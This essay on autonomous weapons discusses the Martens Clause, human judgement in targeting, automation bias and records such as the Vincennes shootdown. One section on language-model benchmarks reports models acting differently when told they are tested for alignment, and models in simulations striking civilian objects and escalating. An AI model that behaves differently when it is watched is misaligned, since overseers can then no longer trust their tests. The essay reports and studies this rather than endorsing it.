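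Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge and scholar, argued that when a rule of humanitarian law is open to doubt, lawyers should choose the meaning that best fits humanity and public conscience. For example, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If a commander has a working radio link and an officer with time to look at the image, a judge could use the Martens Clause to decide that "feasible" verification includes asking the officer. This would put a human in the loop in many operations, but not where the link is down or the officer could add nothing.

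On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon that violates either is illegal even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Heyns seems to adopt this reading when he writes, in paragraph 100, that the clause prohibits weapons that run counter to the dictates of public conscience. Mauri describes several scholars who defend something similar, often because they believe in natural law, the idea that some legal norms exist whether or not states have consented to them. This is the only reading on which the clause could outlaw version B by itself.

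The International Court of Justice gave the broad reading some support in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held that Albania should have warned the ships. It relied partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and not on the 1907 convention on mines, which applied only in wartime. But the court invoked humanity to require a warning to people in danger, and did not object that a mine explodes without anybody deciding that it should.

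The International Court of Justice discussed the Martens Clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the clause no longer applied because the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols had supplied the complete code that the delegates of 1899 were waiting for. The court rejected this argument, saying that nobody should doubt the clause's continuing existence, and called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

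The judges cited the clause to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, but did not use it to declare them illegal. They found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but could not say whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. Since the clause did not settle whether a weapon that can destroy a city is legal, it is unlikely to settle the question for an autonomous drone that kills one fighter.

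Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented because he thought the court should have gone further. In his view, the Martens Clause gave sufficient authority to treat humanity and public conscience as principles of law that could govern military conduct when no treaty rule did. He thought the principles stayed the same but their practical effect changed with weapons and with what the international community would tolerate, so they might allow a method of warfare in one age and forbid it in another. Opponents of autonomous weapons need this kind of reading, and it comes from a respected judge, but it did not persuade the court. Mauri adds that many governments told the court that the clause had no binding effect of its own.

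The *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000 supports the middle position. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was trying Bosnian Croats over the massacre of more than a hundred Muslim villagers at Ahmići in 1993. The judges, with Cassese presiding, said that state practice contradicted the idea that humanity and public conscience had become independent sources of law. But they said courts must refer to these principles to define the scope of a rule that is not rigorous or precise enough. They suggested that a series of attacks might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect on civilians, even if the legality of each attack was unclear.

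The reasoning in *Kupreškić* could matter a great deal when one classifier repeats the same borderline judgement across a fleet of drones. A lawyer who looked at each attack separately might find nothing clearly illegal, but that reasoning would allow a court to consider the attacks together.

In the same judgment, the judges also used the clause more ambitiously. They found that customary law had come to forbid reprisals against civilians, reasoning that humanity and public conscience could make up for thin state practice. Cassese had argued for this approach in his academic work. The United Kingdom's 2004 military manual rejected the tribunal's reasoning as unconvincing, so governments may not accept new customary rules on this basis.

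In the trial of the Krupp industrialists at Nuremberg, an American tribunal described the Martens Clause as a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions do not cover. Human Rights Watch quotes this description, which makes the clause sound like an independent source of law, but Mauri lists the trial among the cases where judges used the clause to confirm a result they could already reach under existing law. Courts have otherwise used it to support a new interpretation, or to reject the argument that whatever is not forbidden must be allowed. According to Mauri, nobody has yet treated a weapon as illegal on the basis of the clause alone. This record fits Cassese's reading better than either of the others.

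### Whether existing law leaves a gap

Anyone who argues that the Martens Clause requires a human in the loop has to show that existing law leaves a gap, that the clause can fill it, and that the principle of humanity requires a human decision, not just a humane result. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt denied in 2013 that there is a gap. According to Amoroso, Schmitt argued that the clause applies only where there is no more specific rule, and that weapons law already has many rules that lawyers can extend to autonomous weapons.

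Human Rights Watch replies that these rules apply only in general terms. All weapons must comply with distinction and proportionality, but no treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets, and those who drafted the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen them. This isn't enough to show a gap in the law, because no treaty deals specifically with most new aircraft either, and few people would deny that humanitarian law applies to bombing from them.

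Amoroso has a better answer to Schmitt. He thinks Schmitt's argument would make the clause irrelevant today, and that it resembles the Russian argument the court rejected in 1996. He also doubts that lawyers can mechanically apply principles that developed around human-controlled weapons to such a disruptive technology. The comparison with Russia is a little unfair, since Schmitt can accept that the clause is still in force and say only that the existing rules already decide whether a given attack was lawful, as they do in the drone case.

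Those rules do not expressly specify who must select the target, and this may be the gap that the Martens Clause addresses. If so, the clause prevents anyone from treating the omission as permission, but treating it as a prohibition would be just as unjustified.

Heyns's two paragraphs are difficult to combine. If humanitarian law already implicitly requires a human decision, as Asaro argued in 2012, there is no gap for the Martens Clause to fill. The clause might still be evidence that the requirement already exists, but other evidence would have to support the same conclusion, and Article 1 of the Hague Regulations provides little.

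Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept that existing law does not contain what they want. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the physicist Mark Gubrud points out that the rule of distinction cannot demand perfection from machines when soldiers also make mistakes in smoke or under fire. He adds that a commander who knows how often a weapon misreads a scene might be able to take responsibility for the judgement of proportionality, much as commanders do when they send soldiers who may misread it. Gubrud thinks that campaigners cannot derive their opposition from just war theory or humanitarian law and "need to declare new principles".

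Gubrud also mentions a treaty exception that counts against an implicit requirement that a person choose each target. In 2008 many states agreed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. They exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. He sees no clear reason not to call such weapons autonomous. The states allowed them because better target recognition made them less dangerous to civilians. Manufacturers design them mainly for use against armoured vehicles, which usually have people inside. If these governments had believed that the law already required a person to choose each target, they would hardly have exempted a weapon because it chooses well.

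### Whether the clause can fill it

Amoroso supports a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but he does not think the Martens Clause can provide one. He argues that states never meant to make humanity and public conscience formal sources of humanitarian law, so even widespread hostility to a weapon does not make it illegal. He quotes the jurist Theodor Meron, who warned that the clause "does not allow one to build castles of sand" but thought it could help decision-makers adopt a more humane position when the law already offers some basis for it. Amoroso therefore sees the clause as a way to reinforce other objections and persuade hesitant governments to negotiate.

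Human Rights Watch is less consistent about the Martens Clause. It acknowledges that experts disagree about the clause's legal force and says that the clause at least gives states factors to consider, yet it concludes that fully autonomous weapons would contravene both humanity and public conscience. It recommends a new treaty, which would be useful under any reading of the clause but is necessary only if the clause does not already prohibit these weapons. A campaigner could reasonably say that a treaty would remove doubt and add bans on development and production, but would then be conceding that there is doubt.

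Asaro returned to the subject in 2016, in the chapter *Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause*. *Jus nascendi* means roughly "law being born". In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, he writes that the clause invites moral reflection on the role of humanity and public conscience "in articulating and establishing new" humanitarian law. This use of the clause is more cautious than Heyns's and much easier to defend. It gives governments a reason to consider a rule requiring human decisions, but the commander who launched version B could still say that no such rule bound him.

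Sparrow tries to make the broad reading more workable by explaining what the public conscience is. In his view, it consists of the conclusions people reach through open debate, in which they have to give each other reasons. The more perspectives the debate includes, the less likely its conclusions are to express only somebody's interests. He distinguishes the public conscience from "the conscience of the public", which is the sum of what people happen to think. Polls measure that sum, and their results depend on how the questions are worded.

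A medieval ban on crossbows shows why he wants so many perspectives. In 1139 a church council prohibited their use against Christians and called the crossbowman's art hateful to God. Mauri attributes the moral feeling behind the ban to chivalric society, which found it intolerable that a peasant with little training could shoot down a knight. A debate that included peasants might have reached a different conclusion.

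Sparrow's account improves on counting how many people hold a view, but a court would have trouble using it, because somebody has to decide when the debate has been open enough and what it has concluded. If the proof of a conclusion is a treaty between governments, the treaty makes the weapon unlawful and the Martens Clause adds nothing. If judges or philosophers can announce the conclusion before there is a treaty, governments that disagree will say that nobody gave those judges or philosophers the power to do so. Sparrow says only that a broad reading of the clause may make autonomous weapons illegal under existing law if public conscience already forbids them, and he does not claim that it does.

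In practice, the clause may have most effect when governments review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether the Protocol or any other rule of international law would prohibit its use. The clause is in Article 1 of the same treaty, so reviewers have good reason to consider it. They might, for example, reject a version of the drone that learns during its mission, or limit how long the drone may search. However, as Heyns notes, states carry out these reviews themselves and cannot be required to disclose the results, so the clause's effect would depend on their good faith.

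### Humane treatment and human decisions

Heyns ends paragraph 89 by warning that taking humans out of the loop "also risks taking humanity out of the loop". "Humanity" can mean humaneness, which concerns how people are treated, or the quality of being human, which any procedure without a person lacks by definition. If the Martens Clause uses the word to mean humaneness, Heyns's warning is a prediction about what machines will do. If the clause means human agency, the warning is true whatever machines do, but we need a reason to read the clause that way.

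Military manuals use "humanity" to mean humaneness. The British manual of 2004 and the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 define it in nearly the same way, as forbidding suffering, injury or destruction that is unnecessary for a legitimate military purpose. The idea goes back at least to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small explosive bullets. Mauri explains that these bullets caused worse wounds than ordinary ones but were no better at disabling a soldier. We can check whether a weapon meets this standard by looking at what it does to people.

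Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but he agrees with the definition written by armies that, in humanitarian law, "principles of humanity" refers to limits on the methods and means of warfare, which he describes as distinction, proportionality and the avoidance of evil means. He adds that people use the phrase more broadly when they discuss the moral foundations of the law, and as a philosopher he is tempted to read it as referring to moral principles that human reason discovers. Even on this wider reading, the fact that people discovered a principle does not mean that only people can carry it out.

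Human Rights Watch also begins with humaneness, using a dictionary to define humanity as the quality of being humane. It argues that treating others humanely requires the compassion to want to minimise harm and the judgement to know how. It says that a machine cannot feel compassion because it has never suffered, and that programmers cannot prepare it for every situation.

The part about judgement is a claim about how well the weapon performs. If a weapon cannot recognise that a man is trying to surrender, it will kill people whom the law protects, and this is inhumane in the ordinary sense. The part about compassion is different because, although compassion often leads people to act humanely, an act can be humane without it. Suppose a soldier captures an enemy instead of killing him only because headquarters wants to question him. The prisoner is treated more humanely than he would have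 been by a soldier who pitied him but fired anyway. If the clause protects people by requiring humane treatment, it is hard to see why it should also require the attacker to feel something.

Human Rights Watch makes a separate appeal to respect for dignity, which concerns the process behind an attack rather than its outcome. This appeal does support requiring a human decision, but it relies on the arguments about dignity that were hard to reconcile with the use of bombs and artillery. Amoroso contrasts Asaro's claim about arbitrariness with the reply of the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who holds that a targeting decision has to meet the objective requirements of humanitarian law and that it does not matter who makes it. Amoroso accepts that this and similar criticisms are partly right, because arguments that rely on humanity alone take too much for granted.

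He then tries to defend the appeal by pointing out that ideas of humanity change. What counts as inhumane depends partly on how people now understand it, so the reference to public conscience can give the principle some content. This may be right, but it makes the principle much less independent than Heyns suggested, because whether it requires a human decision would depend on whether enough people, or governments, think it does.

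Gubrud is the most open about the change of meaning. He notes that writers on the laws of war use "Principle of Humanity" for the rule against needless cruelty and inherently inhumane weapons, and he describes his own principles as an expanded version. They require that a human decide on any use of violent force, even by robots against other robots, that at least one person answer for each decision, and that nobody be killed or coerced on the decision of a machine. He calls a commander's general authorisation for a fixed area and period a pretence of responsibility, so he would reject version B even in the thirty-minute search of the desert.

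Gubrud's own examples show that the two meanings of humanity can lead to opposite conclusions. He imagines a missile that destroys itself harmlessly if it detects people near its target in the last second, when no human could react. This would make the attack more humane, but the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill. He also compares dropping a 500-pound bomb on a building where civilians may be present with sending in a robot that recognises people carrying weapons. If no radio link is available, someone who cares about humaneness should probably prefer the robot, while someone who insists on human agency should prefer the bomb, or no attack at all. Gubrud concedes, on grounds of humaneness, that systems that shoot down incoming missiles need an exception, because people cannot react in time and lives depend on it.

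Gubrud and Heyns have a reason for wanting people to make the decisions. Gubrud argues that a community that kills feels the burden of it, and that as long as conflict remains human, people can decide that they have had enough. Machines built to carry out military doctrine, he warns, might not stop. Heyns recalls that the people who made the central military decisions in the world wars later founded the United Nations, and he sees this as a result of insisting on human responsibility for killing.

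This is an important argument against handing the conduct of a war to machines, but its implications for individual attacks are less clear. The leaders Heyns mentions did not approve each shot, and they presumably wanted peace because of the scale of the destruction. A government that sends version B into the desert for thirty minutes can still count the dead and call off the war. The worry grows as weapons operate for longer and in greater numbers, and above all if they begin to respond to each other.

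The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, defends human agency in another way. In working papers for the CCW meetings, which Mauri analyses, it argues that only human beings can break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. It also appeals to compassion, much as Leveringhaus appeals to the freedom not to shoot. Mauri sympathises with the Holy See but thinks the appeal to compassion has at best moral relevance, since the law does not require anyone to spare a legitimate target. The argument about the spirit of a rule is better suited to law, since a rule sometimes produces a result that its drafters would have rejected. But a human decision is then valuable because it prevents a bad result, and nobody has suggested that shooting the man in the drone case went against the spirit of the rule that allowed it.

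### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon for reasons of humanity before armies use it widely. In 1995, the CCW states adopted a protocol that forbids laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Human Rights Watch shows that the language of the Martens Clause was prominent in the discussions. At a meeting the ICRC convened in 1991, its lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck urged states to take the clause's criteria into account, and several speakers called weapons designed to blind socially unacceptable. The ICRC used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War to show the public what such an injury means. During the negotiations, Chile said it hoped to prevent inhumane technologies rather than have to remedy the misery they might cause.

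The precedent supports Amoroso's view of how the clause works. The clause helped to persuade governments, but the ban came from the protocol. Doswald-Beck herself said that decisions to restrict particular weapons "may be based on policy considerations". In December 1995 the European Parliament declared that deliberate blinding contravened custom, humanity and public conscience, which sounds like the broad reading, but it did so in a resolution urging states to ratify the new protocol.

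The objection to blinding lasers was also about what they do to people. A soldier who loses his sight is disabled for life, long after he has stopped being a threat, and it makes no difference to him whether a person or a computer aimed the beam. The ban would apply even if an officer fired the laser after careful thought. It therefore rests on humanity in the sense of humaneness, as the ban on explosive bullets did, and is not a precedent for a rule about who decides to fire.

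The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is still a useful model in some respects. It does not cover blinding as an incidental effect of the legitimate use of lasers, for instance in rangefinders, so states banned one purpose without banning the technology. A treaty could similarly forbid weapons designed to select people as targets and still allow missile defences. But few armies depended on blinding lasers in 1995, so they lost little by giving them up. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban on autonomous weapons is more urgent because they would affect warfare far more, but that larger effect also gives armies a much stronger reason to resist a ban.

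## Experiments on how humans and machines decide

The law of war leaves room for argument about who must decide, so much depends on what a human decision adds. Defenders of the arbitrariness argument contrast a person who considers each case with a machine that only processes it. Part of that contrast is empirical, and researchers have measured how far experts differ over identical cases, how readily people accept a machine's advice, and how language models answer military questions. Hardly any of these studies involved serving officers or real targeting software, so they bear on the drone case only indirectly.

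### Identical cases, different answers

Some of the best-known evidence that experts are inconsistent comes from an insurance company. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was advising the company, had the idea of asking many of its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, to price the same realistic cases. He also asked the executives how much two random underwriters would differ, and recalls in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that they expected about 10%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out.

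With a gap of that size, one underwriter might ask $9,500 a year for a policy and another $16,700, an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. Kahneman called this kind of unwanted variation "noise", and an exercise that measures it a "noise audit". Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, point out that many organisations assign professionals to cases arbitrarily but still expect identical cases to receive similar treatment. When underwriters are assigned this way, the price a customer pays depends partly on which underwriter handles the file.

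The audits were consulting exercises, and later accounts differ on the details. Insurance Thought Leadership reports 48 underwriters, while Barnes & Thornburg's *The noisy business of the law and insurance claims* reports 50 and adds that a second insurer had a difference of nearly 60%. Pricing a policy also differs from approving a strike, because an underwriter can choose any figure, whereas the officer in version A can only approve or refuse. Two officers who see a clear picture of a man with a rifle may nearly always agree, and noise matters more when the image is unclear.

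A study of criminal judges is closer to Asaro's own comparison with courts, in which he treats a hearing before human beings as the model of a decision that is not arbitrary. The average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. The cases were hypothetical and nobody had a hearing, but differences this large suggest that a real defendant's sentence also depends heavily on which judge he gets.

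He could reply, rightly, that two judges may both deliberate carefully and still disagree. Noise is therefore not evidence of thoughtlessness, but it does show that human deliberation cannot guarantee consistency.

Some inconsistency may be welcome. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* quotes his definition of noise as "the variability where you don't want it". Leveringhaus values a soldier's freedom not to shoot, so he would presumably want some officers to spare lawful targets whom others would kill. An officer who shows such mercy has done more than the law requires, but when two officers disagree about whether a farmer is a fighter, one of them has made a mistake. A noise audit would record both kinds of disagreement in the same way.

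### Two officers and one classifier

To illustrate inconsistency in the drone case with invented numbers, suppose an image is unclear and each of two officers would independently approve the strike with probability 0.7. Both would approve 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would refuse 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They would disagree the remaining 42% of the time, so whether the man lives may depend on which officer is on shift.

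An army might respond by requiring both officers to approve. This would lower the chance of a strike from 70% to 49%, but it would not make the decisions more consistent, because two such pairs of officers would reach different results about half the time.

A deterministic classifier always gives the same output for the same input, but it will also repeat an error on every similar person. Suppose an army's drones come across 100 shepherds whose staffs look like rifles from above. In one case, a different officer judges each image, and each officer has a 5% chance of mistaking the staff for a rifle. In the other, a single classifier judges all the images and has a 5% chance of having a fault that makes it mistake every staff for a rifle.

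| | 100 officers judging separately | One classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of shepherds killed | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no shepherd dies | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that all 100 die | Practically none | 5% |

The officers will almost certainly kill somebody by mistake, while the classifier will probably kill nobody but might kill everyone. Engineers could check the classifier for this fault before launch by testing it on pictures of shepherds, and one correction would repair every drone. But they would have to think of shepherds first, and a large fleet could kill many people before anyone noticed the pattern.

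Real cases would be more complicated. Officers who trained together probably share some errors, so their mistakes may cluster too. A real classifier receives a slightly different image whenever the light or the angle changes, so it may identify the same staff correctly in the morning and misidentify it at dusk.

### Following the machine's advice

In version A, the software has already proposed an attack when the officer judges the image. Her approval adds little if she accepts whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias".

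Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission to study how people respond to a robot's advice. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Each picture had a symbol that meant either "enemy" or "civilian ally". One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its opinions were random, and it contradicted the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

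In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot or a life-sized projection of it. When the robot contradicted them, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases. In the second, 423 people in the United States took part online and changed theirs in 67.3% of cases. Participants also changed their decisions about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. When the robot agreed with them, almost nobody changed an answer.

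This deference made them much less accurate. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. A humanlike manner had little effect on how often people deferred. Online participants deferred to the talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain device that displayed its answer in a text box in 65.1%.

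People deferred to the advice less often when their first answer had been right. They were also more reluctant to reclassify a civilian as an enemy than an enemy as a civilian, which suggests that people keep some restraint even when they get bad advice.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble how armed forces detect threats. It was mainly a test of memory, and the participants had no military expertise. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct, so they could not easily discover that the robot was guessing. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If they believed that, following the robot's advice was not foolish. Every adviser was a machine, so we cannot tell whether participants would have deferred as much to a confident human colleague.

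In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared human and AI advisers. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they faced ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

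Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Among the thoroughly tested advisers, the human analyst persuaded participants most often, while among those still in testing the algorithm did.

The estimated probability that people would change an answer after advice from AI also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But the figures combine changes after good and bad advice, so changing less often is not necessarily a sign of better judgement.

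Most participants were also very bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, where guessing would have given 2.5, even though they had no time limit and nothing was hidden from them. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser. An officer whose job is to identify targets should be better at the task and so have less reason to rely on one.

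For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the advice of AI in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

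The cadets also responded to advisers roughly as one would want an officer to. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made no significant difference.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better than the public at recognising the aircraft during practice (77% correct against 52%), although the estimates adjust for this. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar. Because the cadets answered the survey for course credit, their results may not apply to officers many hours into a shift.

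The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include trials in which people kept an answer that was already right, so it is weak evidence that they distrusted the machine.

Whether people could check the advice probably explains much of the large difference between these results and those of Holbrook and colleagues. In the simulated drone mission, the symbol had disappeared and participants had to rely on memory, while in the easier aircraft rounds the relevant features were still visible. If this explanation is right, the officer in version A is a much better safeguard when she has a clear image and time to study it than when she has a blurred image or only the software's summary. This fits Asaro's conditions for human approval.

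Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they receive the machine's recommendation. This reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. It may help, but participants in Holbrook's own study had already committed to a decision before they received the robot's recommendation, and most still reversed that decision.

Better software could make the officer less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the software get 500 images right has little reason to check the next one carefully. An army that improves its software may therefore have fewer mistakes overall, but its officer may miss a larger share of those that remain.

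People may defer less to machines on moral questions than on what a picture shows. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers on ethical decisions in the military, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Several doubted that it understood morality, and one objected that a computer program "does not know moral correctness". This is some evidence that an officer might keep her own view about whether a lawful attack is warranted, the second threshold in Heyns's account. But the participants were describing their own reasoning, and people may not notice when advice has influenced them.

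### Language models on military questions

Most of the new tests of machines concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Armed forces are starting to use these models for planning and advice. The tests are more relevant to the hope that a sophisticated machine could one day make the wider judgements that distinction and proportionality require. They provide almost no evidence about whether a drone can recognise a rifle.

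Language models, as normally used, choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios written by experts. They changed the country and added sentences that raised the pressure to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend a response, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of these prompts.

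That result sounds worse than it is, because all five answers had to match. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would pass that test only about 44% of the time. At least four of the five answers matched on 67% of the prompts. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the options on each run and used a setting that allows a good deal of randomness. An army could fix the order and reduce the randomness, and the model would then give the same answer more reliably. But if the order had been influencing the answers, it would still do so, and nobody would notice.

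The wording of a question can greatly affect the answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. He varied five facts, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start.

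The sentence lowered the average willingness to go to war from 20.72 to 7.29. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.83 to 0.06. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 models. When the sentence was included, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This change occurred mainly because success and domestic support had less influence, and the weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

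Chupilkin avoids calling this deception. The experiment was also artificial, since it described casualties only as "high" or "low" and concerned starting a war, not choosing a target. People also often behave better when they know they are being watched, and he had no human participants for comparison. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who thinks thorough testing gives better assurance than an officer's judgement, because testing offers little assurance if the machine behaves differently once the test is over. The problem is less likely to affect a simple classifier, which receives no prompt about being evaluated.

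In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested compliance with humanitarian law more directly. They adapted 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had experts in military law annotate each one. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. The researchers asked nine models to recommend a course of action and counted how often the recommendation was lawful.

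Small models designed for equipment in the field had a rate of legal violations approaching 70%, and the leading commercial models did much better. Models also did worse when the researchers withheld information or compressed the models to run on weaker hardware. They committed fewer violations when they had to set out their reasoning first.

These results matter because armies most want autonomy where the enemy has cut communications. A weapon there cannot consult a large model in a distant data centre, so it has to rely on its own sensors and the computing that fits on board. Hardware and small models will improve, so the 70% figure may soon be out of date. For now, a good score by the best commercial model is weak evidence about what a drone could do alone. The scenarios are also written descriptions, in which somebody has already identified the people and buildings that a real weapon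 would have to recognise.

Earlier results are mostly of historical interest because newer models have replaced those tested, but they show why the method of testing matters. GPT-4o was among the models that scored above 93% in most categories of military doctrine in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), although even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. But in the 90 simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked some civilian objects. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini, and the models tolerated more harm to civilians as the crisis went on. Knowing a rule in an exam did not ensure that a model would follow it under pressure, and the same is true of soldiers.

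Simulated crises can exaggerate the danger as well. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in charge of opposing nuclear states. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, and under pressure they reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew. But in one scenario, the model was told that defeat would destroy its country and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalated after reading this may have been following its instructions.

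### What a better experiment could settle

An army could run a better experiment than any of these. It would collect 1,000 images from real operations in which investigators had since established who was a fighter. One group of experienced officers would judge the images without the drone's software, the software would judge them on its own, and a second group of officers would judge them with the software's proposals in front of them. The researchers could then measure which arrangement was most accurate, which was most consistent, and how often the second group caught the software's mistakes.

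If the software alone did best on every measure, the army would have no reason based on accuracy or consistency to keep an officer in the loop, but Asaro would still object to version B. If the officers did best, someone who rejects the arbitrariness argument could require human approval until the software improved, without believing that the man in the drone case had a right to a human decision. Both sides could therefore accept all the data and still disagree about whether he had that right.

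The experiment could, however, show that the argument applies to more killings than its defenders expect. Asaro accepts approval only from someone who has really judged the case. If trained officers working at operational speed deferred to random advice as often as the participants in the simulated drone mission did, many of their approvals would not qualify, and the deaths in version A would be open to the same objection as those in version B. A government that banned version B but allowed version A would then have protected very few people from the wrong Asaro describes. An army could test its own officers by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into training exercises and counting how many they reject.

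## Records of weapons and targeting systems in use

Combat records cover trained crews, working weapons and real deaths, all of which the laboratory studies lacked. However, nobody can repeat an attack with the human removed to compare the results, and the armed force that carried out the attack usually holds most of the evidence.

### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once, but Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire, so the attack had a human in the loop.

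The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Crowe, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from a joint military and civilian airfield. It flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. When Rogers learned of it, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

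Rogers's crew gave him false information. One man queried the aircraft's transponder, a device that replies with an identifying code, and reported a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, though the airliner was not sending it. Investigators thought the equipment might have picked up a different aircraft, because it kept searching the area around the airfield unless someone moved it by hand to follow the target. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, another man began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, when it was climbing. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, perhaps only because they had heard him say it. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

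Aegis had collected accurate data throughout. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types, which he called "a matter for human judgment". Time reported in 1988 that the blame had fallen on the men, not the machines. Blame is hard to divide between them, however, because Crowe also wanted the navy to consider a display showing the crew whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

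A machine programmed to fire only on a descending aircraft would have spared the airliner. But Crowe doubted that the mistakes changed the result. Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, a program that followed the navy's rules would probably have fired too. Crowe was clearing officers of his own service, so his opinion calls for some caution.

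According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the crew of a second American ship, the *Sides*, identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the *Vincennes* launched its missiles. If this secondary account from an Iranian history website is accurate, two trained crews reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, much as the insurance underwriters did about the same policy.

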